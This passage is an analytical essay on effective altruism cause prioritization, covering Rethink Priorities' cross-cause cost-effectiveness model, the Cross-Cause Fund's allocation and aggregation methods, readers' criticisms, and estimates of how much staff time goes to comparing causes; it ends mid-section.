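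|---|---|---|
| Project with a 20% chance of any effect, and a 45% chance that the effect is harmful | 0.2 basis points | 13 |
| Bed nets | – | 19 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low welfare ranges | – | 73 |
| Project with a 90% chance of any effect, 45% harmful | 1.5 basis points | 200 |
| Project with a 90% chance of any effect, 10% harmful | 7.2 basis points | 844 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' ranges | – | 1,132 |
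| Project that Duffy considered implausible | 567 basis points | 67,125 |

Existential risk work would have to reduce risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as bed nets. On these figures, a donor who cares only about people in the next few generations could reasonably choose existential risk work over nets. A donor who also values hens would have to believe in one of the implausible projects to strongly prefer existential risk work to cage-free campaigns, unless they gave hens much less weight than Rethink Priorities does.

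Risk aversion again changed the ranking. Projects whose effect, if they had one, was 45% likely to be harmful became worse than doing nothing once the donor was slightly averse to making no difference. Those with a 10% chance of harm could remain better than doing nothing at small to moderate levels of this aversion.

The estimates don't allow for diminishing returns. A comment on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* suggested that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk was probably very cost-effective, but that donors and governments would eventually spend at least tens of billions, with returns 10 to 100 times lower. Given how much Coefficient Giving alone now commits to AI, donors should assume the lower returns. Dividing the estimate for the project with 7.2 basis points by ten would leave about 84 years per $1,000, only four times as good as nets.

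### Criticisms of the model

Readers of the 2023 model disagreed about whether it undervalued or overvalued work on existential risk. One thought its settings undervalued long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰, because future civilizations might take stars apart for energy and run vast numbers of digital minds, and suggested valuing survival at 10⁷⁰ happy lives. The team replied that users can raise the speed of expansion and the number of minds per star, and that the donor's real problem is how to feel about very low odds, which doesn't depend on the exact size of a huge payoff.

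Another reader pointed out that, with today's population, humanity would have to survive for about 10⁶⁰ centuries to reach 10⁷⁰ lives, so the risk in each century could be no more than about 1 in 10⁶⁰. The first reader expected a far larger population, and said that worlds with almost no later risk hold most of the value even if they are unlikely. This reply is partly persuasive, but it makes the answer depend on probabilities too small for anyone to tell apart.

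Several readers found the AI settings too pessimistic and thought $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success. The team answered that the problem may be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or easy enough to be solved without the gift, and that companies and governments would still need to adopt any technical solution. The team conceded that so much money might well be more likely to have some effect, good or bad.

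With the default settings, a project against natural disasters also appeared about as cost-effective as the AI projects. One reader took this as a reason to distrust the defaults. The team explained that over 1,000 years, much of the value of such work comes from preventing disasters that kill many people without causing extinction. It also agreed that readers should put very little trust in the defaults. It had hoped to supply authoritative numbers, but its members couldn't agree on them. Another reader warned that many users would keep the defaults anyway.

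The comparison between causes is also uneven because the model follows the effects of preventing extinction for 1,000 years or more, but takes the benefits of health charities from existing estimates and leaves out any long-run effects on economic growth. The team replied that modelling every side effect would add so much guesswork that the choice of side effects might determine the ranking. That is a fair reason to leave them out, but it also applies to effects in the far future, which the model includes despite a great deal of guesswork.

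Rethink Priorities itself identified what may be the model's most serious weakness, which is that it treats its inputs as independent of one another. If projects are more likely to backfire in the same futures where humanity would spread quickly through space, the harm falls on the most valuable futures and the expected value could be hugely negative. Suppose a project prevents extinction in two cases, each with a future worth 1 unit, and causes it in one case with a future worth 100. It succeeds twice as often as it fails, but its total value is −98 units. No one has shown or ruled out such a link.

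### Davis's case for more uncertainty

Davis (2025) argues in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* that most interesting choices between causes rest on philosophical evidence too weak to justify confidence that any one cause is best. To rank causes, a donor must decide which beings count, how to treat risk, and what to do when moral theories disagree. Small changes to any of these decisions, or to the list of projects being compared, can change which cause ranks first.

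Davis thinks that the rules for combining moral theories may matter more than the theories themselves, and that the evidence for any one rule is poor. He thinks effective altruists, who are sceptical of conclusions that depend on a single randomized trial, should be at least as sceptical of conclusions that depend on intuitions about thought experiments. A shorter version, *We Should be Uncertain about Cause Prioritization in Philanthropy*, repeats the philosopher Charles Mills's joke that philosophers run experiments by resting a hand on the forehead for half an hour or more and then announcing the results.

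The choice between A and B supports his point. B is worth 0.01, 100 or 180 lives depending on the donor's attitude to risk, and no trial could show which figure is right. Anyone confident that AI safety is a better cause than bed nets, or the reverse, must also be confident about which attitude to risk is right.

However, cage-free campaigns did better than nets in every column of Duffy's main table, so a donor who accepts the moral weights can be fairly sure of that comparison without choosing a theory of risk. Davis would point out that the moral weights also depend on philosophical judgments.

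One reader of Davis's essay, who believed that there are no moral facts independent of what people value, asked why a donor shouldn't simply endorse whichever views seem best to them. The reader agreed with Davis that not every answer is acceptable and had some sympathy with his conclusion, but wanted a fuller explanation of what moral uncertainty means if there is no independent truth to be uncertain about. The objection matters in practice because a donor who is deciding what kind of donor to be may have less reason to hedge between several attitudes to risk than one who is trying to discover the correct attitude.

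Davis's argument does more to undermine confidence than to guide donors. It doesn't support splitting money equally between causes, because an equal split is itself a rule for combining views and has no better evidence behind it than the other rules. In *July '25 EA Newsletter Poll*, Tremlett (2025) used the essay to ask readers how they deal with this difficulty and observed that no neutral position is available. For example, donors who are too uncertain to change causes are still choosing to support their current one.

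## The Cross-Cause Fund: turning many worldviews into one allocation

Despite Davis's doubts about ranking causes, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donors' money among different causes. Its staff must allocate every dollar, so they need an aggregation method, a rule for combining several worldviews into one decision. The organization had tried out several such rules two years earlier in two online tools.

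### The Portfolio Builder and the Moral Parliament

*An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence* (Fischer, 2024) presented both tools in July 2024. The Portfolio Builder lets a user divide a budget between global health, animal welfare and existential risk, after choosing how fast returns diminish in each cause, how often projects fail or backfire, and an attitude to risk.

Rethink Priorities points out that risk-averse donors have an extra reason to spread their money. Suppose two unrelated projects each have a 50% chance of achieving something. Funding one gives a donor a 50% chance of making a difference, while funding both raises it to 75%.

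In one published example, the team assumed good results for health and animal projects, and poor odds but enormous payoffs for existential risk projects. Maximizing expected value put the whole budget into existential risk. The team then added what it called "a bit of risk aversion" by raising probabilities to the power of 1.54, which moved the whole budget to health and animals. That power corresponds to the level of risk aversion Duffy had treated as moderate.

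The Moral Parliament deals with disagreements about values. Someone equally confident in Kantian ethics and common sense can seat ten delegates for each. Every worldview has settings for whose welfare counts, whether future people matter, and how much risk is acceptable. The tool's Kantians, for instance, give animals no weight and care only about justice and equity. The user then picks from 19 hypothetical projects and chooses a decision rule.

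Rethink Priorities filled one parliament with delegates meant to resemble effective altruists, using a 2019 survey of the movement. Two-thirds of them were utilitarians. The researchers gave this parliament nine projects, three from each cause, and changed only the rule:

| Rule | How it works | What the parliament funded |
|---|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Follow the worldview with the most credence | Catastrophic risk projects |
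| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | Average the scores, weighted by credence | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Look for projects that many delegates rank highly | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Look for projects that many delegates find acceptable | A broad mix, with little for standard health projects |
| Moral marketplace | Give each worldview a share of the budget to spend | A very broad mix |
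| Nash bargaining | Let the worldviews negotiate over their shares | Almost the same very broad mix |

Even a donor who had settled every moral question might therefore not know where to give. The team also spent many hours discussing the settings for projects and worldviews, and struggled to agree on them even though no money was at stake.

### The fund and its first distribution

Real money was at stake from May 2026, when Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund. Donors pay into a single pool, and the organization divides the pool among eight other funds, which choose the charities. It charges no fee. Readers' comments on the launch allocation imply roughly this split:

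| Cause | Recipient funds | Share at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | EA Animal Welfare Fund (13%); the Navigation Fund's general farm animal fund and cage-free fund (33% together) | 46% |
| Global catastrophic risks | Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund and Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund; Sentinel Bio, which works on biosecurity | 36% |
| Global health and development | GiveWell's All Grants Fund; the Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18% |

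Rethink Priorities says on its home page that it is less confident in the split among the three catastrophic risks than in the rest of the allocation, because the split depends on very uncertain guesses about how much of the total risk comes from each.

Nenadov Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution exceeded $700,000. If the launch split still applied, about $320,000 of it went to animals.

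The percentages were calculated for a budget of $200 million, nearly 300 times the $700,000 in the pool. Rethink Priorities explains in its *Frequently asked questions* that each gift becomes part of a "megadonor" big enough to use up the best opportunities in a field. But $700,000 is too little to use up much of them, so under the model, someone committed to a single worldview would put the whole sum into one fund. The larger budget makes sense if the pool grows quickly or other donors follow the same split. Otherwise, some of the money goes to funds that would be good choices only after many millions of dollars had gone elsewhere.

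The Portfolio Builder team had suggested another approach for small donors: work out the ideal split for the whole community, compare it with current giving, and fill the largest gaps.

### Estimating what each fund does

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* first estimates how much good each recipient fund does with extra money, before applying any worldview. The researchers simulate the results thousands to millions of times, using units that suit the work, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering averted. They sort the effects into six periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years ahead, and estimate how quickly each fund's returns diminish.

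These estimates involve considerable judgment. For cage-free campaigns, Duffy started with two figures for The Humane League, a charity that runs them. Animal Charity Evaluators put its results at 2 to 44 hens per dollar, which Duffy turned into a distribution with an average of 14. The charity reported 2 hens per dollar for 2015–2024. Duffy thought this was too cautious and multiplied it by 6 to 15, then cut the result by 70% because the next dollar probably achieves less than past dollars did. Duffy weighted the two sources equally and estimated about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

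Grilo questioned this calculation in the comments on Rethink Priorities' account of the distribution, and Duffy found that the published range had wrongly ended at 22. Grilo also pointed out that the evaluator's figure, too, was an average of past spending, so it needed a cut, though one smaller than 70%. Even a 70% cut would only halve the combined estimate, to about 5 hens per dollar. Duffy agreed that marginal estimates would be better but thought other factors affected the allocation more.

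### Scoring the funds under a worldview

A worldview in the model includes a moral weight for each kind of effect, a view of the future and an attitude to risk. The model launched with 14 worldviews, each with its own credence. Rethink Priorities gave 60% credence to consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. One reader had far less confidence in it and preferred W. D. Ross's account of competing duties, which the model didn't include. The organization concedes that its versions of non-consequentialist theories only imitate what those theories would likely recommend, because the model has to reduce every option to a single number.

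The basic score for one kind of effect is:

**score = moral weight × sum over all periods of (effect in the period × weight on the period)**

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example with data from March 2026. GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 years of life in the first period, then 910, 325 and 65 in the next three. Under a worldview that weights the four periods at 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7, these add up to about 12,892 years. Adding the fund's effects on disability and income brings its total score to 20,024.

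Some worldviews distrust the most optimistic simulations. If p is a result's percentile, a sceptic of this kind counts everything up to the 97.5th percentile in full, ignores everything above the 99.9th, and uses this weight in between:

**weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))**

A result at the 98th percentile gets about 22% of its normal weight, and one at the 99th gets 1%. The program then divides by the average weight. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 1% chance of doing 100 units of harm, for an expected value of 9. The sceptic discards nearly all of the benefit but none of the harm, so the score falls to about −1. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the 97.5% threshold is a judgment call and that a different one would change the results.

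Attitudes to risk also affect how much weight animals get. Suppose one donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a chicken's pain counts as much as a person's and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing, while another is certain that it counts half as much. If they maximize expected value, both give the chicken's pain a weight of 0.5. If they square probabilities, the first donor's weight falls to 0.25 while the second's stays at 0.5. The model therefore keeps the probability that an animal matters at all separate from how much it matters if it does.

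### Combining the scores

Suppose there are only two worldviews, one focused on the present and one on the future:

| Worldview | Credence | Health | Animals | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-focused | 0.6 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Future-focused | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Credence-weighted score | | 6.4 | 1.6 | 400.6 |

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness means funding whatever has the highest credence-weighted score. Here that is AI, which keeps getting money until its returns fall to about 1/63 of their starting level. The donor thinks the present-focused worldview is more likely to be right, but its scores are too small to affect the decision.

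If the money is split among worldviews in proportion to their credences, 60% goes to health and 40% to AI. The size of the scores doesn't matter, because the future-focused share would go to AI whether AI scored 1,000 or 2.

In Nash bargaining, the donor raises each worldview's gain to the power of the donor's credence in that worldview, multiplies the results, and chooses the split with the largest product. If neither side gains anything without an agreement, the best split is about 56% for health and 44% for AI. Health gets slightly less than 60% because money for AI is worth a great deal to one side and a little to the other.

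Averaging scores also requires both rows to use the same unit, which the worldviews themselves don't guarantee. If the donor divides every future-focused score by 1,000, that worldview's ranking and ratios stay the same, but under averaging, health now beats AI by 6.0 to 1.0. The other two methods give the same answers as before. Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty with chickens and people. Rethink Priorities avoids an arbitrary choice for each worldview by giving a year of human life with a disability a weight of 1 in all of them, but people with different worldviews might also disagree about how much that year matters.

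Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars roughly in proportion to their credence in different moral views. This seems natural, but Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant found that no existing account of moral uncertainty supported it, and they developed a bargaining theory that does. Rethink Priorities commissioned a report on aggregation methods from Lloyd.

The organization runs six methods, gives each a credence, and averages the resulting allocations, which limits the damage if one method is badly wrong. It advises against giving any method more than half of the total credence. With equal credence in the three methods above, AI would get about 61% and health about 39%. But averaging is itself a method, and the credences are as hard to justify as the choice of a single method. In the example, AI's share can be anywhere from 40% to 100% even if the donor's moral views don't change.

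The program allocates the $200 million in 100 steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the scores of the funds that received money, so a different fund may come first in the next step. In the example, the present-focused worldview funds only health until health's returns fall to a fifth of their starting level. After that, animals, which score 2, begin to get some of its money.

### What has changed since the launch

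The current version differs from the one that produced the 46% figure for animals:

| Part of the model | At launch | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation methods | Nine | Six |
| Effect of AI on other work | One discount for every fund except the AI fund | A separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 |
| Effects in later periods | One weight per period | Separate weights for effects that may fade and for effects that may be good or bad |
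| Animals | One weight per species | A probability that the species matters, and a weight if it does |

The change to later periods helps because donors can have different reasons for ignoring the far future. One donor may expect a project's effects to fade within a century. Another may expect them to last but have no idea whether they will be good or bad overall, which philosophers call cluelessness. At launch, both would have entered the same low number. They may now enter different numbers, and evidence that the effects last would change only the first donor's allocation.

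### Why AI does not get more

In Rethink Priorities' explanation, AI's huge potential scale is only one consideration. Many AI projects are speculative, other charities help people today, and even slight risk aversion or cluelessness favours a more varied portfolio. The scores from March 2026 show how much the attitude to risk matters. They come from a worldview that counts only humans and gives effects more than 500 years ahead a weight of 0.1:

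| Fund | Maximizing expected value | Sceptical of the best outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's nuclear fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Longview's AI fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

For the sceptic, all three catastrophic risk funds become harmful, the AI fund by far the most. Under any worldview with this attitude and a similar view of the future, the AI fund gets nothing, however large the budget.

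The AI fund also does badly under expected value, scoring only a tenth as much as biosecurity or nuclear work. A donor with this worldview and $100 million would give $60 million to Sentinel Bio and $40 million to the nuclear fund. AI gets no money in any of Rethink Priorities' worked examples using these data, including one that combines future-focused, animal-focused and health-focused worldviews. Many people who work on existential risk would find this ranking strange because they think AI is the greatest danger.

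The AI fund's low expected value is also very sensitive to its inputs. The table implies that the benefits the sceptic discards are worth about 2.76 × 10³¹ and that everything else comes to about −2.65 × 10³¹. These nearly cancel, and the fund's expected value is what remains. If the benefits were 4% smaller, it would be zero, and if they were 40% larger, the AI fund would beat biosecurity. Nobody can estimate the effects of AI grants anywhere near that accurately.

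The aggregation methods further restrict funding for AI. A worldview that strongly favours AI can determine the whole budget if the program averages scores, but only its share if the program divides the money by credence. In one of Rethink Priorities' examples, a future-focused worldview has 20% credence and a sceptical one has 80%. Averaging sends all of a $10 million budget to biosecurity, while dividing by credence sends $2 million there and $8 million to GiveWell.

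Animal causes benefit from the same restrictions. Many of the worldviews give animals substantial weight, campaigns help large numbers of them cheaply, and the results are easier to observe than a change in extinction risk. Their share is limited because good animal projects can absorb less money than health projects can, and because some worldviews give animals little weight.

One reader felt instinctively that animals should not get two and a half times as much money as people. Rethink Priorities says that putting humans first may reflect bias more than fairness. That is possible, but the model's moral weights also began with researchers' judgments, so the reader's view can't be dismissed just because it is an instinct.

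### The 40 percent AI discount

At launch, Rethink Priorities cut the scores of every fund except the AI fund by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe or make other projects pointless. A reader still doubted that 46% of the money should go to ordinary animal projects when AI might soon transform the world.

Davis replied that 40% was large enough to cover both possibilities. He added that a gift to an animal fund doesn't commit the fund to today's projects forever. Its staff can adapt, and AI might help them, for example by making farm conditions much cheaper to monitor. The reader thought that organizations tend to be slow to change, and that people who work on biosecurity could switch to new tasks more easily than people who work on animals. Neither had evidence about how well charities adapt.

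Davis said he arrived at the 40% by informally asking several people who work on cause prioritization or AI, some of them at AI labs, and combining their answers with his own judgment. He called it an approximation without a rigorous model behind it, and hoped to replace it with the results of a formal survey or expert panel.

The exact figure mattered less than one might expect. Davis reported that a 90% discount gave AI little more money and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, probably because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear work. The March scores suggest one reason. After a 90% cut, GiveWell still scores about 1,980 in the sceptic's column, which is better than any negative score, so the cut can't persuade a donor to fund something they think is harmful.

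The finding is reassuring about the choice of 40%, but it doesn't show that the allocation is right for someone who expects AI to change everything. Such a person would probably also disagree with the estimates for the AI fund itself, which the discount doesn't change.

A single discount also can't change the order of the other seven funds, because it reduces all their scores by the same proportion. Davis saw reasons to treat them differently. For example, some AI catastrophes might involve engineered diseases, so stockpiles of protective equipment could be useful even if AI becomes the main danger. With the current multipliers, a donor could give biosecurity 1.2 and a slow-moving policy campaign 0.3.

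### The quiz for donors

Donors who disagree with these inputs can use the *Donor Compass*, a quiz with four main questions that runs a version of the model on their answers. There, Rethink Priorities recommends its own default allocation for most people. Anyone who gives more than $500,000 to the fund can submit a preferred split from the quiz.

The AI question confused some users. It asked how much priority to give to reducing existential risk from AI, but the slider set the discount on everything else. One user and a colleague couldn't work out what 20% or 50% meant. That user also found the advanced mode, which shows all the inputs, hard to use without specialist knowledge. This makes the quiz a weaker safeguard, because donors can't correct assumptions they don't understand.

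### The researchers' backgrounds and funders

Laing, who had criticized the moral weights, also worried about who had built the model. He asked the AI system Claude to classify the researchers' earlier work, and the results leaned strongly towards animals and catastrophic risks. By his count, half the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare, and nobody had a special interest in global health. He thought this mattered because the project involved perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions.

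Davis answered that no organization in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, including his own, and that this is why his organization publishes its assumptions. He also said that Laing had identified the wrong people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started out in global health research, and health specialists had commented on the model. Davis himself had founded a health charity, managed grants for the EA Animal Welfare Fund and supported many AI projects. He compared Laing's method to counting how many of GiveWell's staff had worked on malaria and treating that as evidence against its malaria recommendations. Laing said he would be quite concerned if most of GiveWell's staff had worked on malaria.

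The mistake was understandable, because Laing had found the researchers' names on a team page that the fund's website linked to, and that page did not identify van Schoubroeck as the leader.

Davis wanted critics to point to specific inputs that were wrong. Laing replied that excellent researchers can reach opposite conclusions from different starting points, as the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman did. Economists can compare rival schools, but almost nobody besides Rethink Priorities builds models like this one, so he thought the organization had a special duty to keep its team balanced. He also felt it answered criticism with clever defences and rarely changed its mind. Davis apologized for seeming defensive and said some people from each of the three causes thought the organization was too friendly to at least one of the others.

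A model that draws complaints from every side may still be biased, because one group may be right. Davis's request for specific errors is reasonable, and Grilo's questions about hens show that outsiders can find them. But a bias could come from many small choices that are each defensible. The best test would be for a second team with different views to fill in the same model independently, so donors could compare the two allocations.

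A separate concern is that Rethink Priorities has received money from the organizations that run seven of the eight recipient funds. Coefficient Giving, Longview, the Navigation Fund and the EA Animal Welfare Fund have given it grants, and GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have paid it for research. One Rethink Priorities employee advises the EA Animal Welfare Fund, though not on grants to Rethink Priorities, and two former employees work at the Lead Exposure Action Fund.

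The organization discloses its financial ties and says that nobody outside it chose the recipients. Davis thought that earlier research on lead had made the estimate for the lead fund more accurate, and it probably did. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. But the organization chose funds partly because it could get data on them, which is easier when the two sides already know each other, so an equally good fund without such contacts may be missing from the list.

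### The far future and the ants

Another reader asked whether the results depended heavily on whether a donor gave zero or nonzero weight to effects more than 500 years ahead, and the team confirmed that they could. In the March example, the weight on that period would have to fall from 0.1 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ before GiveWell scored higher than Sentinel Bio under expected value. A donor who maximizes expected value therefore needs to decide whether the weight is zero, but not whether it is 0.1 or 0.01.

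The team answered that the fund does not rely on one setting. At launch, five of the 14 worldviews, which together held 30% of the credence, excluded everything more than a century away. This keeps the far future from deciding the whole allocation, but the 30% figure is another judgment call with a large effect on the result. Duffy also acknowledged that the estimates for catastrophic risks are largely based on a time of perils followed by lasting safety, and wanted later versions to include other possibilities.

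Grilo thought the model treated uncertain effects inconsistently, because it counts effects more than 500 years ahead but leaves out the effects on ants and termites when a cage-free campaign changes how much land farmers use to grow feed. Duffy replied that researchers have established methods for modelling catastrophic risks and at least agree that the end of civilization would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether a change in land use is good or bad for soil animals. Laing would have left out both the far-future effects and the effects on soil animals.

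Duffy's distinction has some merit, but people who agree that extinction is bad can still disagree about whether a particular grant makes it less likely. Laing noted that people still argue over whether work on AI risk has done more good or harm so far, and the AI fund's negative score under the sceptical worldview reflects the same doubt.

In May 2026, the team promised a detailed sensitivity analysis, which would show how far the allocation moves when the inputs change. In its FAQ, Rethink Priorities still tells readers to check back soon. Until the analysis appears, donors can change one input at a time in the Donor Compass's advanced mode, but this won't show what happens when several inputs are wrong together.

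## How much cross-cause research gets done, and whether it changes decisions

Very few people do the kind of research behind the Cross-Cause Fund. In early 2025, a team at Rethink Priorities estimated how much staff time ten organizations spent on each kind of prioritization, and published the figures in *Doing Prioritization Better*. The table gives them in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on something count as one.

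| Organization | Within causes | Ranking causes | Across causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rethink Priorities | 30.9 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Global Priorities Institute | 4.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| Open Philanthropy | 59 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ambitious Impact | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 80,000 Hours | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 32 | 0 | 0 |
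| Longview Philanthropy | 5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| EA Funds | 7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Published total | 198.1 | 19.5 | 3.95 |
| Share | 89.4% | 8.8% | 1.8% |

(The last two columns actually add up to 19.55 and 3.9. The team seems to have added Longview's 0.05 to the wrong total, which doesn't affect the rounded shares.)

The team worked mostly from public staff lists and checked some figures briefly with the organizations. It counted only the 39 researchers among GiveWell's 77 employees. For GovAI, it counted 22 staff outside operations, 15% of the time of 20 affiliates, and about seven full-time equivalents for fellows on three-month placements.

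### How far to trust the count

These counts depend heavily on what qualifies as prioritization. Of Open Philanthropy's 59 people, 45 were grantmakers. A grantmaker who chooses between two AI safety proposals is ranking options, as every funder does. GovAI mainly studies threats from AI rather than ranking projects. The team also put all five of 80,000 Hours' people in the first column because the organization had just decided to concentrate on AI. Based on their earlier work, three would have counted as ranking causes, one as working within causes, and one as working across them.

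| Version of the count | Within causes | Ranking causes | Across causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 89.4% | 8.8% | 1.8% |
| Without GovAI and the 45 grantmakers | 83.8% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| The same, with 80,000 Hours' earlier work | 81.0% | 15.6% | 3.4% |
| As published, without the Global Priorities Institute | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The cross-cause share stays below 4% in every version. Raising the published share to 10% would require reclassifying about 18 people. The team's list, which it offered as an illustration, omits Founders Pledge, the Center on Long-Term Risk and all the individuals who compare causes before they give. The two groups work mostly within causes, so including them would probably lower the share.

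The figure for ranking causes is less reliable, because four-fifths of it comes from the Global Priorities Institute, which, according to the team, generally didn't compare causes or interventions by name. Its philosophers instead worked on questions a donor may need to answer before ranking causes, such as whether it is reasonable to stake everything on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

The team also had a stake in the result, since most of the cross-cause staff time it found was its own. When Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund a year later, it cited the 2% figure as evidence of neglect and asked readers to donate to its research. It described the figure as a share of all of effective altruism's "prioritization resources", which overstates what a count of staff at ten organizations can show. The arithmetic is correct, but a small share doesn't prove that the work is underfunded.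 The work may need fewer people, as dividing a hospital's budget between departments takes fewer people than treating its patients.

One reader objected that the shares depend on how finely the team divides causes. Comparing farmed and wild animals counts as ranking causes if the team treats them as separate causes. With a single cause that covered everything, all prioritization would happen within it.

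The authors replied that a finer division would change the labels more than the substance, since someone who compares farmed with wild animals still hasn't compared either with nuclear security. The reader suggested that overlapping comparisons could connect the causes indirectly. For example, if farmed animals rank above people, and wild animals above farmed animals, then wild animals rank above people. The authors thought this would seldom work, because researchers in different causes use different units and standards of evidence, and often don't estimate cost-effectiveness. In the end the reader thought the results were probably robust.

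### The missing research of 2020

People had complained about the shortage before anyone counted staff. The author of *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, a 2020 essay, had run London's effective altruism community and then worked on policy in the British Parliament. He had expected the movement to keep finding better causes, but after nearly a decade it was still recommending bed nets and AI research. He listed five kinds of research he wanted and scored the movement on each:

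| Research wanted | Score out of 10 | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Broad searches for causes, and comparisons between them | 5 | Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge studied causes but seldom compared them |
| Priorities under different moral views | 0 | A few small groups, but no systematic work |
| How to use political power or media influence instead of money | 2 | No organization working on it |
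| Evidence on growth and policy, beyond randomized trials | 1 | GiveWell had twice planned to expand into this and fallen short |
| Practical evidence on improving the long-term future | 6 | Much research, but little comparison of causes |

That comes to 14 out of 50, or 28%. The scores are one person's impressions, and he admitted that he hadn't spoken to every organization.

He offered four explanations. A large funder can act on its own research, but a new research group must first find someone who will listen. Groups that already do something similar make the field look occupied. The work draws on ethics, economics, history and international relations, and few people know enough about all of them. Finally, most funders have already chosen a cause.

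A researcher at the Global Priorities Institute agreed that there was too little research but thought people were looking for the wrong kind. Economists who study climate policy build a simple model of the whole economy and climate and look for the policy with the best result, rather than listing every consequence of cutting emissions. Donors could use similar models to decide how to divide money between, say, economic growth and safety. Another reader pointed out that such models' results depend heavily on a few numbers, and asked who was measuring them. The researcher agreed that more measurement would help, but didn't expect the institute's two new economists to do it soon.

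Ozzie Gooen, who worked on forecasting tools, put more blame on funding. New projects were often too small for Open Philanthropy and too big for EA Funds. Funders also worried that bad research could do harm, so they trusted few people to lead it. He thought Rethink Priorities was the best candidate if someone would pay. Rethink Priorities has since done some of the work that scored zero, by building tools that show what different moral views imply for donors.

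### Closures and narrower aims

Other organizations have closed or narrowed their work. The Future of Humanity Institute shut on 16 April 2024. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* relays the institute's account that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. On its closing page, it lists its publications and 20 academic workshops and says other researchers will continue parts of the work, but gives no reason for closing.

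Coefficient Giving also wound down a team in mid-2025 that had prioritized among global catastrophic risks. Its former leader explained that the grantmakers already had broad remits and knew their fields better than the team did. The team ended up supporting assorted projects, and senior staff doubted that it would answer their most important strategic questions. The leader thought separate teams worked better in global health, where researchers can review unfamiliar studies and build quantitative models. Unlike the Oxford closures, this one is some evidence about the value of the research. It counts against using separate teams to compare risks, but less clearly against research comparing causes such as AI and malaria, which wasn't the team's job.

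In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it planned to do little or no research into careers in areas other than AI. The organization had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and it explained that AI able to match people at most tasks might plausibly arrive by 2030, leaving limited time to influence it before laws and norms took hold. It admitted that other areas would become more neglected and that the change might not work out.

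A critic argued that 80,000 Hours was in effect declaring the analysis finished. Koehler, replying for the organization, said that people and organizations have always needed some intermediate goal in order to do good. That is true, but a group that stops studying the alternatives is less likely to notice when one of them becomes better. 80,000 Hours plans to look for signs that it has made a mistake, but the examples it gives are news about AI's likely path and about its own effectiveness, so it might miss a discovery in global health or animal welfare.

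EA Funds has moved in the same direction. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, it is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with an AI fund, at a time when employees of AI companies may have billions of dollars to donate.

### Whether more comparison is worth buying

Suppose one cause has three projects that do 8, 10 and 12 units of good per dollar, and another has three that do 1, 1 and 25. The first cause has the higher average, so a donor who chooses the cause with the best average and then the best project within it gets 12 units per dollar, while one who compares all six projects gets 25. If the last project did only 5 units, ranking the causes first would find the best project with less work. The value of cross-cause research therefore depends partly on whether projects differ more within causes or between them. The staffing count lists this as a question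 for further research.

They also accept that specialists are the better choice for a donor who is confident about both morality and the facts, or when expertise in one cause can move a great deal of money. Suppose a specialist can make a $100 million health programme 10% more effective, which is worth $10 million. For the same salary, a generalist could find a project in another cause that does twice as much good per dollar. Moving the whole budget there would be worth $100 million, so the generalist is the better hire only if there is more than a 10% chance that the funder moves it. That chance is close to zero for a foundation with a fixed cause.

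80,000 Hours' early *Cause overview* estimated that prioritization research might influence billions of dollars a year, at a cost of a few million, and argued that it was likely to matter more to new funders than to established ones. The money expected from AI companies makes this argument more relevant now, though many of the donors may already favour AI as a cause.

Uncertainties that cancel out when comparing options within a cause, such as how much a hen matters, also remain when comparing causes. The reply in the staffing count is correct that refusing to compare causes doesn't make a donor any less uncertain, but a donor has little reason to pay for research that doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

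On balance, there is a good case for hiring a few more cross-cause researchers, because four or five salaries are tiny compared with the money at stake. Justifying a much larger expansion would require evidence that funders act on the results.

### Money that moved between causes

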